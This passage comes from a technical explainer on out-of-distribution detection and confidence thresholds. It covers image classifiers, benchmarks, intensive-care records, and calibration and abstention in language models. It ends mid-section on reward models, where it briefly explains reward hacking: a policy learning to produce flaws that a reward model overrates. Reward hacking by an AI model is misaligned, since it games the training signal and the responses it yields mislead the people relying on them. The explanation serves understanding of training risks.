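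Distance also doesn't measure U, the density among unfamiliar inputs. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best score is the value itself, with an AUROC of 0.921. A perfect model of the familiar inputs has an AUROC of only 0.855, because it scores −3 as more suspicious than 2. Among familiar inputs −3 is rarer, but unfamiliar inputs are almost never near it either. The same problem affects generative models, which learn the distribution of familiar inputs directly. If familiar pictures included 1,000 equally common breeds of dog and 10 of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall, a model of individual breeds would rate each dog as 100 times as unusual as a cat.

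Results from other fields are more encouraging than these examples suggest:

- Laser scans of streets: *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.911 and an FPR@95 of 40.1% for a method based on feature density. In one scene, a deep ensemble's predictive entropy missed a placard and instead flagged the border between a sidewalk and vegetation, a familiar but ambiguous area. The density method reduced this confusion, though it still flagged some familiar fences, poles and cyclists.
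- Brain recordings: in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), generative methods detected recordings with an altered sampling rate better than classifier-based ones did, even with only 125 training samples. Detection generally improved with more data, especially when it came from more people.
- Imagined movements: *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on its ordinary task predicted how well it detected unfamiliar brain signals. The exceptions were DDU and DUQ, two methods that use density or distance in feature space, so a team can't judge those by accuracy alone.

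### Learning from examples of unfamiliar inputs

Distances use only familiar data. A team that can collect examples of unfamiliar inputs can give the network information about the other side as well. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss on familiar inputs + α × average over the K classes of −log p_i on outliers

With ten classes, the added term is smallest, at 2.30, when all the probabilities are equal. It rises to 4.68 if the network assigns an outlier to one class with 95% probability and divides the rest evenly among the other nine.

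Outlier exposure caused the drop of more than 10% in accuracy under covariate shift mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues measured it with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures from TIN-597 as outliers. The shifted inputs were similar photographs from two other collections and pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy on familiar pictures, and it did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training.

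Rashid and colleagues added an "other" class, so the classifier does not have to express unfamiliarity as uncertainty between cat and dog. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural way to correct the mismatch, provided the examples in that class represent what the system will encounter.

That condition is hard to meet. A ResNet-18 was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, and tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It recognized bottles and cans as "other", which makes sense because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Rashid and colleagues' results with miscellaneous pictures suggest that a broader "other" class can work well. However, it takes more effort to collect and train on, and it can still miss something new. Li and colleagues point out that in autonomous driving, each unexpected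 object may be different from the last.

A detector may also learn to recognize the dataset its examples came from. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that fitting a detector on examples from the dataset used to test it inflated its measured performance. Detectors fitted on other datasets scored lower, but the gap shrank as more datasets were added and was still shrinking when the researchers ran out of them. Using varied datasets therefore seems worthwhile, although these experiments don't establish how much variety is enough.

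### Combining scores and using larger models

A hybrid detector combines information from the features and the logits. A score based on the logits may miss an airplane whose label is clear, but a score based on the features may still catch it if those features are unusual. Li and colleagues tested this by normalizing softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, then adding them. The sum improved detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, also failed to outperform the separate scores consistently.

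Hybrids need little extra computation if the network is already trained, but they can't recover information that the network discarded. The logits are computed from the features, so if the network computes the same features for dogs as for cats, both scores fail. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results from combining several scores, including on datasets not used to tune the method. Adding more scores eventually stopped helping, which makes sense if the extra scores mostly repeated the same information.

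Larger models pretrained on broader data address the loss of information more directly, because they may learn features that the final task doesn't require. Li and colleagues compared 12 models, the largest of which was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images. Detection generally improved with scale. On ImageNet-OOD, however, even the linear classifier with access to the unfamiliar pictures had an AUROC below 0.95 with the largest model. Practical detectors, which had no such access, did worse.

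Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining comes from having already seen the "unfamiliar" classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, did much better on ImageNet-OOD. This improvement is useful if the pretraining data also covers what the system will meet in use, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle objects that are new to it.

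Higher accuracy doesn't reliably mean better detection, so detection needs its own test. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on eight unfamiliar test sets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined when advanced training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best for every network. A team that retrains its classifier for slightly higher accuracy may therefore make detection worse, and may need a different score as well as a new threshold.

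## Testing a detector before relying on it

A score that does well in a paper may do poorly on another team's network. Krumpl and colleagues found that performance varied even among networks that differed only in how they had been trained. A team therefore has to test its own detector on the kinds of input that could cause the failure it wants to prevent.

### Choosing the failure and the test inputs

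Suppose an animal shelter uses the cat-dog classifier to sort photographs. Any wrong label is a nuisance, and most will probably be on ordinary cats and dogs, so the shelter needs to test whether the detector catches wrong labels. If the same classifier controls a cat flap, the serious mistake is opening the flap for a raccoon, and the owner needs to test the detector on unfamiliar animals.

Most systems face several kinds of unusual input, and a detector can handle one kind well and another badly. The team should collect each kind separately:

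| Kind of input | Examples | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary photographs of cats and dogs | Accepting a wrong label or rejecting a right one |
| Near new class | Wolves, raccoons | Accepting the picture |
| Far new class | Airplanes, textures | Accepting the picture |
| Covariate shift | Blurred photographs, cartoons of cats | Accepting a wrong label or rejecting a right one |
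| Camera fault | Black, white or grey frames | Accepting the picture |

The last row is worth testing even though it looks easy. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) assembled 17 sets of simple synthetic pictures and suggested that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white or grey picture, while softmax confidence accepted none. The Mahalanobis distance and two related scores each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks, although they were often among the best on real photographs.

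New classes that resemble the trained ones are harder to find, so a team may test the detector on a trained class labelled as unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how this can make the result misleading. In a test on scanned documents, memos served as the unfamiliar class, although they were in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, because it correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The preprint has a single author, but the mechanism is simple, and the same correction raised the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance from 0.555 to 0.937.

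A team with data on cats, dogs and rabbits can train a network on cats and dogs only and test it on rabbits. This measures how well the method detects a class missing from training. The deployed network, which is trained on all three, still needs its own test on other animals.

### Setting the threshold and making a fair comparison

The team should set the threshold using only held-out familiar data. If they adjust it until the detector catches the airplanes in the test set, the test result no longer predicts how many new kinds of object will get through. Any unfamiliar examples used for tuning should come from different classes than the test examples, and preferably from a different source.

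Even a threshold chosen this way is an estimate. If a team sets it to accept 95% of 1,000 held-out pictures, the true rejection rate for familiar inputs could plausibly be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The team can get a separate estimate of that rate from a second set of familiar pictures that it didn't use to choose the threshold.

For each kind of input, the team should then report the AUROC and the number of failures the system accepted at that threshold. The AUROC helps compare scores, and the count measures the failures users will experience.

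Testers should also compare an ensemble with a larger single network that uses similar total compute, as well as with one ordinary member. If they fit a temperature or choose a score for one, they should do the same for the others. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet pictures and found that softmax confidence and the maximum logit added almost nothing to the network's running time, while some more elaborate scores took orders of magnitude longer.

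### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs and 1% of them are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. This FPR@95 of 60% is slightly better than the average for softmax confidence in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
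| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 alarms (7.5%) are correct, so a reviewer must check about 13 flagged inputs to find one that is unfamiliar. Another 60 unfamiliar inputs get through and make up 0.63% of the accepted inputs, compared with 1% before the detector was added.

Even a much better detector would not change the reviewer's work much. If it caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs with the same number of false alarms, only 17% of alarms (100 of 595) would be genuine. There are 99 familiar inputs for each unfamiliar one, so false alarms outnumber genuine ones unless the detector very rarely flags a familiar input. To make half the alarms genuine while still catching 40 unfamiliar inputs, the detector would have to accept 99.6% of familiar ones. Loosening the threshold alone would not achieve this, because the detector would catch fewer than 40.

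In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the share of them that the detector flags and f the share of familiar inputs it flags, then

share of alarms that are genuine = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With d = 0.4 and f = 0.05, the result depends heavily on π:

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |

The AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in every row. A test set in which half the inputs are unfamiliar can therefore make a detector look far more practical than it will be in use, unless the team recalculates the alarms for the share of unfamiliar inputs it expects.

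Some of the 495 false alarms may still be useful. If the classifier mislabeled 150 of those familiar inputs, then 190 of the 535 alarms, or 36%, prevented a wrong answer. This is another reason to decide beforehand which failure matters.

### What a test with no misses proves

A team might test 300 airplanes and find that the detector flags all of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the detector misses a share m of airplanes, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

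m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3. With 300 airplanes and no misses, the miss rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 airplanes without a miss. A single miss among the 300 raises the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the kinds of input in the sample. If the 300 pictures were 290 airplanes and 10 wolves, the result for wolves rests on 10 trials, and a miss rate of up to 26% is still plausible. The test gives no bound for raccoons, because the sample had none. The trials must also be independent. 300 frames from three videos of the same airplane are much closer to three trials than to 300.

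### The OpenOOD benchmark

Most teams first compare methods using published results, and these were hard to compare for a long time. Zhang and colleagues looked at more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of test sets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD, runs about 40 methods under common conditions. Version 1.5 has four main tests. The table gives the AUROC for softmax confidence, averaged over the near sets and over the far sets:

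| Familiar data | Near sets | Far sets | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | 0.760 | 0.852 |

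ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets into near and far by what the pictures show. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its sets by how difficult they were for detectors, which explains why the near sets are harder in the last two rows. For CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, softmax confidence did slightly worse on the far sets.

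No method performed best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations before computing the logits, had the highest AUROC on ImageNet's far sets, 0.957, but reached only 0.785 on CIFAR-10's far sets, well below softmax confidence.

### Test sets that contain known classes

A picture in an "unfamiliar" test set may show something the classifier knows. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes:

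| Test set | Pictures with a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some classes overlap by definition. Places has a hayfield category, and hay is an ImageNet class. Other pictures happen to include a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife. Many "striped" textures show zebras, another ImageNet class, so the high confidence that Li and colleagues saw on striped pictures may sometimes have been correct.

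A detector that works properly accepts about 95% of pictures with known objects at the usual threshold. Some SSB-hard pictures contain known objects, and accepting them at that rate would give an FPR@95 of about 40%, even if the detector rejected every picture that was really unfamiliar. The effect may be smaller in practice, because an object half hidden in the background often gets lower confidence than one in an ordinary ImageNet picture.

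Contamination distorts results most for good networks. In one picture, a vision transformer confidently recognised some oranges behind a flying fox, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with rejecting the picture. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from the Species sample, FPR@95 on a vision transformer fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

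NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", was built to avoid this problem. Its creators inspected all 5,879 pictures themselves, which span 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues used, is also hand-curated and has 31,807 pictures from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

NINCO's strict rule that no known object may appear anywhere in an image suits a classifier that may name any object in view. A team testing a system that has to identify the main subject might want to keep a picture of a flying fox that also contains an orange, because "orange" would be a wrong answer.

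Sorting the pictures by class also shows failures that are not visible in an average. The detector with the best average FPR@95 combined the Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained vision transformer. It still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of donuts. The network often mistook the seals for sea lions and the donuts for bagels. With about 92 pictures per class, even if a detector missed none in a class, its true miss rate for that class could plausibly be about 3%.

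The problem in Balachandran's memo, where the known class is in the detector's own reference data, seems to be rare in published benchmarks. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that alarm to the difficulty of the pair. Teams that build their own near sets are at greater risk.

### Tuning, averages and the meaning of "positive"

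Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier papers for tuning their methods on the same unfamiliar pictures they later used for testing. OpenOOD uses separate categories for training, tuning and testing, but a method can still benefit from training on pictures similar to those in a test set. Outlier exposure had the best AUROC on CIFAR-100's two near sets, 0.883, after training on outliers that resemble one of them, Tiny ImageNet. On the far sets it reached 0.814, lower than several methods that used no outliers.

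An average over test sets can hide excellent results on some sets and useless results on others. *RankOOD* (2026) gives OpenOOD's figures for each set. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that uses several layers had an FPR@95 of 2.8% on handwritten digits and 96.6% on scenes. Its average over the far sets was 66.7%.

Papers also define FPR@95 differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, which gives the definition used so far. OpenOOD treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

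The two definitions can give very different numbers for the same detector. In the earlier example with 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar pictures, three unfamiliar ones passed the threshold, for an FPR@95 of 60%. Under OpenOOD's definition, the detector has to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, which here means all five, since four would be only 80%. One of them has a confidence of 0.97, so the detector must flag everything up to 0.97, including six of the 20 familiar pictures, for an FPR@95 of 30%. The AUROC is 0.87 under both definitions.

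### Where softmax confidence and ensembles stand

OpenOOD is still a common yardstick in 2026. RankOOD compares its own method, which trains a network to put all the classes in a typical order for each label, with more than 30 others. The table shows its results for ImageNet-200, where "false alarms" means OpenOOD's version of FPR@95. (RankOOD's tables label the dataset TinyImageNet, but the figures match OpenOOD's for ImageNet-200.)

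| Test set | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, RankOOD | False alarms, softmax confidence | False alarms, RankOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.804 | 0.826 | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| NINCO | 0.863 | 0.880 | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| iNaturalist | 0.928 | 0.947 | 26.5% | 19.4% |
| Textures | 0.884 | 0.909 | 44.6% | 33.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.892 | 0.909 | 35.2% | 30.0% |

The new method beats a 2016 baseline on every set, but by only about two points of AUROC on the near sets. To catch 95% of NINCO's images, it still has to flag 39% of familiar ones, which is too many for a team to keep reviewing.

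Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. On CIFAR-10's near sets, the false-alarm rate of softmax confidence had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three training runs. Researchers also often copy published figures for older methods instead of rerunning the methods. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for example, takes its comparisons from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard.

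Neither OpenOOD's main table from 2023 nor RankOOD's tables include a deep ensemble. The closest method in them is MCD, which gives one network several output layers and trains them to disagree on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. On the near sets, MCD's AUROC was higher than that of softmax confidence for CIFAR-10 (0.910 against 0.880), lower for CIFAR-100 (0.771 against 0.803) and about equal for ImageNet-200 (0.836 against 0.833). Deep ensembles might do better, since their members share no layers, but these tables don't show whether they do. Xia and Bouganis report ensemble results on 200 ImageNet classes, but these can't be compared directly with the tables because they use the other definition of FPR@95.

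*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that a deep ensemble detected new classes similar to the training classes better than a single network's softmax confidence did. The ensemble did better because its confidence on familiar inputs was higher. Its confidence on the unfamiliar inputs was about the same as the single network's, so switching to an ensemble without changing the threshold may not catch more of them.

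Suppose a single network accepts 95% of familiar pictures at a threshold of 0.80, and an unfamiliar picture of a wolf scores 0.84. An ensemble might raise the scores of familiar pictures enough that a threshold of 0.88 still accepts 95% of them, while the wolf stays at 0.84. The new threshold would reject the wolf, but a team that switched to the ensemble and kept the threshold at 0.80 would still accept it.

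### Why tests of errors and of unfamiliar inputs disagree

OpenOOD counts a familiar picture as familiar even if the classifier mislabels it. The ResNet-50 in its ImageNet test labels 76.2% of familiar pictures correctly, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would also accept the 23.8% that the classifier mislabels.

The usual threshold rejects 5% of familiar pictures. Even if all of those had wrong labels, 18.8% of familiar pictures would still be accepted with wrong labels, an error rate of about 20% among those accepted. A team that wants a lower error rate has to accept less than 95% of familiar inputs, whatever score it uses.

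A score can be good at catching wrong labels on familiar inputs but bad at detecting unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. Suppose airplanes are the unfamiliar inputs. Score A catches 70% of the wrong labels on familiar inputs and 30% of the airplanes, while score B catches 30% of the wrong labels and 70% of the airplanes. With 800 wrong labels and 100 airplanes, A prevents 590 wrong answers and B prevents 310. With 100 wrong labels and 800 airplanes, A prevents 310 and B prevents 590. A benchmark that tests only unfamiliar inputs would rank B higher in both cases.

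Researchers have argued about this kind of testing for some time. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues called on the field to reflect on how it evaluates failure detection in image classification. Paplhám and colleagues' 2026 comparison, described earlier, measured how weakly the two rankings can be related.

OpenOOD has a second version of its ImageNet tests that adds images with covariate shift (corrupted pictures, pictures in other styles and newly collected photographs) and counts them all as familiar. This lowers the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.760 to 0.608 on near out-of-distribution images, and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because a person would not call a blurred picture of a dog unknown.

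They have a point when the classifier still labels the dog correctly. But the network's accuracy on the enlarged familiar set was only 54.4%, so it mislabelled many of the added pictures. A team worried about wrong answers would want low confidence on those. The AUROC counts a rejected dog as a failure whether its label was right or wrong. Counting right and wrong labels separately, as in the table of test inputs above, avoids this problem.

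### A test on intensive-care records

Image benchmarks rarely show what happens to users when a detector fails. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) designed a test around a medical decision. Their networks used the first 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The data came from two collections of American records: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at one hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many hospitals. About 13% of the stays in each ended in death. The researchers represented each stay as 588 numbers, such as the average heart rate over the first 24 hours.

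The study compared single neural networks with and without temperature scaling, a network with dropout, a Bayesian neural network and three kinds of ensemble. It also included two simple models of the data, which only measure how unusual a record is and don't predict deaths. On MIMIC-III, an ordinary ensemble and a single network predicted deaths equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.847.

One experiment multiplied a randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 different measurements. Most of the networks and ensembles became worse at detecting the altered data as the values became more extreme, although detection should have become easier. Their AUROC for detection fell far below chance. The theorem about ReLU networks would lead one to expect this. The two models of the data did not have this problem, and neither did the anchored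 ensemble, whose training keeps its members different. However, the anchored ensemble predicted deaths slightly less accurately.

A more realistic experiment left a group of patients out of training, such as women, patients with epilepsy or emergency admissions, and then tried to detect them. No method reliably detected any group except newborns in MIMIC-III, who differed from the other patients on 70% of the measurements. Toure and Stephens's encouraging results for disagreement also came from newborns, so they may reflect an unusually easy case.

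The detectors did barely better than guessing on emergency patients in MIMIC-III, and most of the models predicted deaths in that group with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.75. So doctors would have received worse predictions without being warned.

Moving between the two collections had a different result. Most networks and ensembles did not reliably detect that the records came from another source, although the two collections hardly overlapped when plotted together. But the ordinary ensemble still predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.87 in both directions, so failing to detect the change would have done little harm. A hospital could not have determined from the detection scores alone which of these two situations it was in. It would have needed to record outcomes for some of the new patients and compare them with the predictions.

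## Thresholds and ensembles in language and reward models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The classes are now tokens instead of answers, and several tokens can begin equally good answers.

### Why a low token probability may not mean ignorance

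A model asked for the capital of France might give a probability of 0.40 to starting its answer with "Paris", 0.35 to "The" (as in "The capital is Paris") and 0.25 to "It". Asked for the year of an obscure battle, it might give the same three probabilities to three different years. Softmax confidence and entropy are the same in both cases, but only the second distribution reflects ignorance of the answer.

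An answer's total probability also falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer has a total probability of 0.86 and a 20-token answer only 0.36. One of the baselines in *I-CALM* (2026) corrects for this with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 for both answers. But an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. A sentence with 19 tokens at 0.99 and a date token at 0.30 has a geometric mean of 0.93, so it ranks above a sentence with all 20 tokens at 0.92.

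### Thresholds on multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the whole answer is a single letter. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 14 chat models questions from five datasets and recorded the softmax probability of the letter each model chose. AUROC here measures how well that probability separates right answers from wrong ones.

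They also let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2. With these scores, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 2/3. Most of the models were overconfident, so instead of using 2/3, the researchers chose the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions. The table gives the points per 100 questions for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Always answering | With a threshold |
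|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The threshold improved every model's score here, but Falcon and Mistral still scored slightly below 0, the score for never answering. More accurate models generally had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), but they were not detectably better calibrated. Plaut and colleagues therefore expected later models to have higher AUROCs but not better calibration.

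Newer models do separate right from wrong answers well on some tests. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that return a probability with the option they select:

| Model | AUROC | Share of answers at 0.90 or above | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 69% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 77% | 2.7% |
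| Clef | 0.865 | 65% | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 80% | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 16% | 3.0% |

A threshold of 0.90 gives a different error rate for each model. Solar Decide has a higher AUROC than Kev 4B but more than three times the error rate above the threshold, because Kev's confidence rarely reaches 0.90. A team that replaces its model has to choose the threshold again, as it would after retraining an image classifier.

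### What chat training does to the probabilities

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that pretrained language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the later stages of training that turn them into chat models damage this calibration. Worse calibration doesn't necessarily worsen the ranking of answers by confidence.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference optimization, the stage that trains a model to favor the better of two responses, raised overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) by 0.093 on 500 multiple-choice questions and left accuracy almost unchanged. But after Moon fitted a temperature to each stage, the AUROC differed by at most 0.016 between stages. Preference optimization had mostly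 made the probabilities more extreme, which a temperature can reverse. The four models have closely related training recipes, so this is weaker evidence than four independent cases would be.

Instruction tuning also damages calibration much more in some models than in others. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), training on the Alpaca instruction dataset raised the expected calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B, which was already poorly calibrated, from 0.253 to 0.476, but raised that of Mistral-7B only from 0.089 to 0.099. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full certainty, brought Llama's error down to 0.151.

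Some recent models still give probabilities much higher than their accuracy. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that one model, Laya, gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.716, though only 9.6% were right. Microsoft-Decision-1 was also badly overconfident, but it had an AUROC of 0.811, so a threshold chosen by counting its errors could still have been useful.

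### Unfamiliar questions

Results on less familiar questions are worse. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.736 for a Qwen model in English and 0.648 in Arabic. The two tests used different questions, so language may not explain the whole gap. A second model, Jais, had an AUROC of 0.615 in English and 0.595 in Arabic. Even on the 20% of questions where it was most confident, Jais was wrong 43% of the time in English and 53% in Arabic.

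These tests measure whether confidence identifies wrong answers. Detecting that the questions come from a new source is a separate task, and softmax confidence failed at it completely in Li and colleagues' test on image captions.

For free-text answers, a team can turn the question of correctness into a choice between two tokens. It shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the logits for "True" and "False". This score is called P(True). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calibrates it with

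probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αz + β)))

where z is the "True" logit minus the "False" logit, and α and β come from 500 labelled answers. The score no longer depends on how many ways there are to word the answer. It does depend on the labelled answers, however, and those may not resemble what users ask.

Moon tested this dependence on 12 model versions, with a similar calibration and a threshold of 0.75. When the labels came from the same mix of questions as the test, the models answered 17% of the questions and got 82% of those right. When the labels came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the test questions from another set, PopQA, the models answered 29% and got fewer than 75% of those right, so they would have scored higher by never answering. With labels from PopQA and test questions from TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious, which did less harm. A team can't know which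 of these will happen without labelling some of the new questions.

Moon also tried writing the threshold into the prompt and relying on the model to abstain. An instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A team that needs a particular threshold should therefore apply it outside the model.

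### Repeated samples and separate models

Another way to handle different wordings is to have a model answer the same question several times and compare the meanings of its answers. If "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer, differences in wording are no longer mistaken for uncertainty. The remaining variation comes from the model's own probabilities, and more samples would only measure those more precisely. They can't show what a differently trained model would have answered.

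Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure the two kinds of variation separately:

sampling variation = 1 − average similarity of two answers from the same model

total variation = 1 − average similarity of its answers to those of other models

model disagreement = total variation − sampling variation

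Four invented cases with one other model show what each measure can miss. Similarity is 1 if two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise:

| Answers | Sampling variation | Model disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both models always give the right year | 0 | 0 |
| One always gives a wrong year, the other always the right one | 0 | 1 |
| Both always give the same wrong year | 0 | 0 |
| Asked for any French river, one says Seine or Loire equally often, the other always Rhône | 0.5 | 0.5 |

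If one model keeps making the same mistake, drawing more samples from it doesn't reveal the error, but comparing its answers with a second model's does. Neither measure detects the error if both models keep making the same mistake. Both measures give a false alarm on the river question, where the answers differ but are all correct.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, comparing ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. Among answers with the least sampling variation, the models disagreed clearly more on wrong answers than on right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, sampling variation gave an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o's answers, and total variation gave 0.70.

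The practical gain was smaller on some tasks. At 80% coverage, using total variation instead of sampling variation raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Disagreement between models worked best on questions with essentially one right answer. Models often differed on summaries because many good summaries exist.

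Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. An ensemble of the best available models may therefore have less variety than expected, even when the models come from different companies.

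A team can measure how often models share mistakes before relying on an ensemble of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers from each model and compares all 25 pairings of answers between two models. If one model gives a particular wrong answer four times, the other gives it three times, and their remaining answers are right, then 12 pairings share the mistake and two contain only right answers. Dividing 12 by the 23 pairings with at least one mistake gives a shared-error rate of 52%.

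Token probabilities help only a little in choosing among several answers to one question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), token scores were better at comparing different questions than at comparing answers to the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. However, the two comparisons use different measures, and the difference was statistically clear in only 34 combinations.

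### How reward models combine their scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. If the reward model scores responses with some flaw too highly, the policy learns to produce that flaw, which researchers call reward hacking. Training therefore pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model gets wrong, whereas an image classifier might receive an unfamiliar image by accident.

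As with logits, only differences between scores matter in training. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

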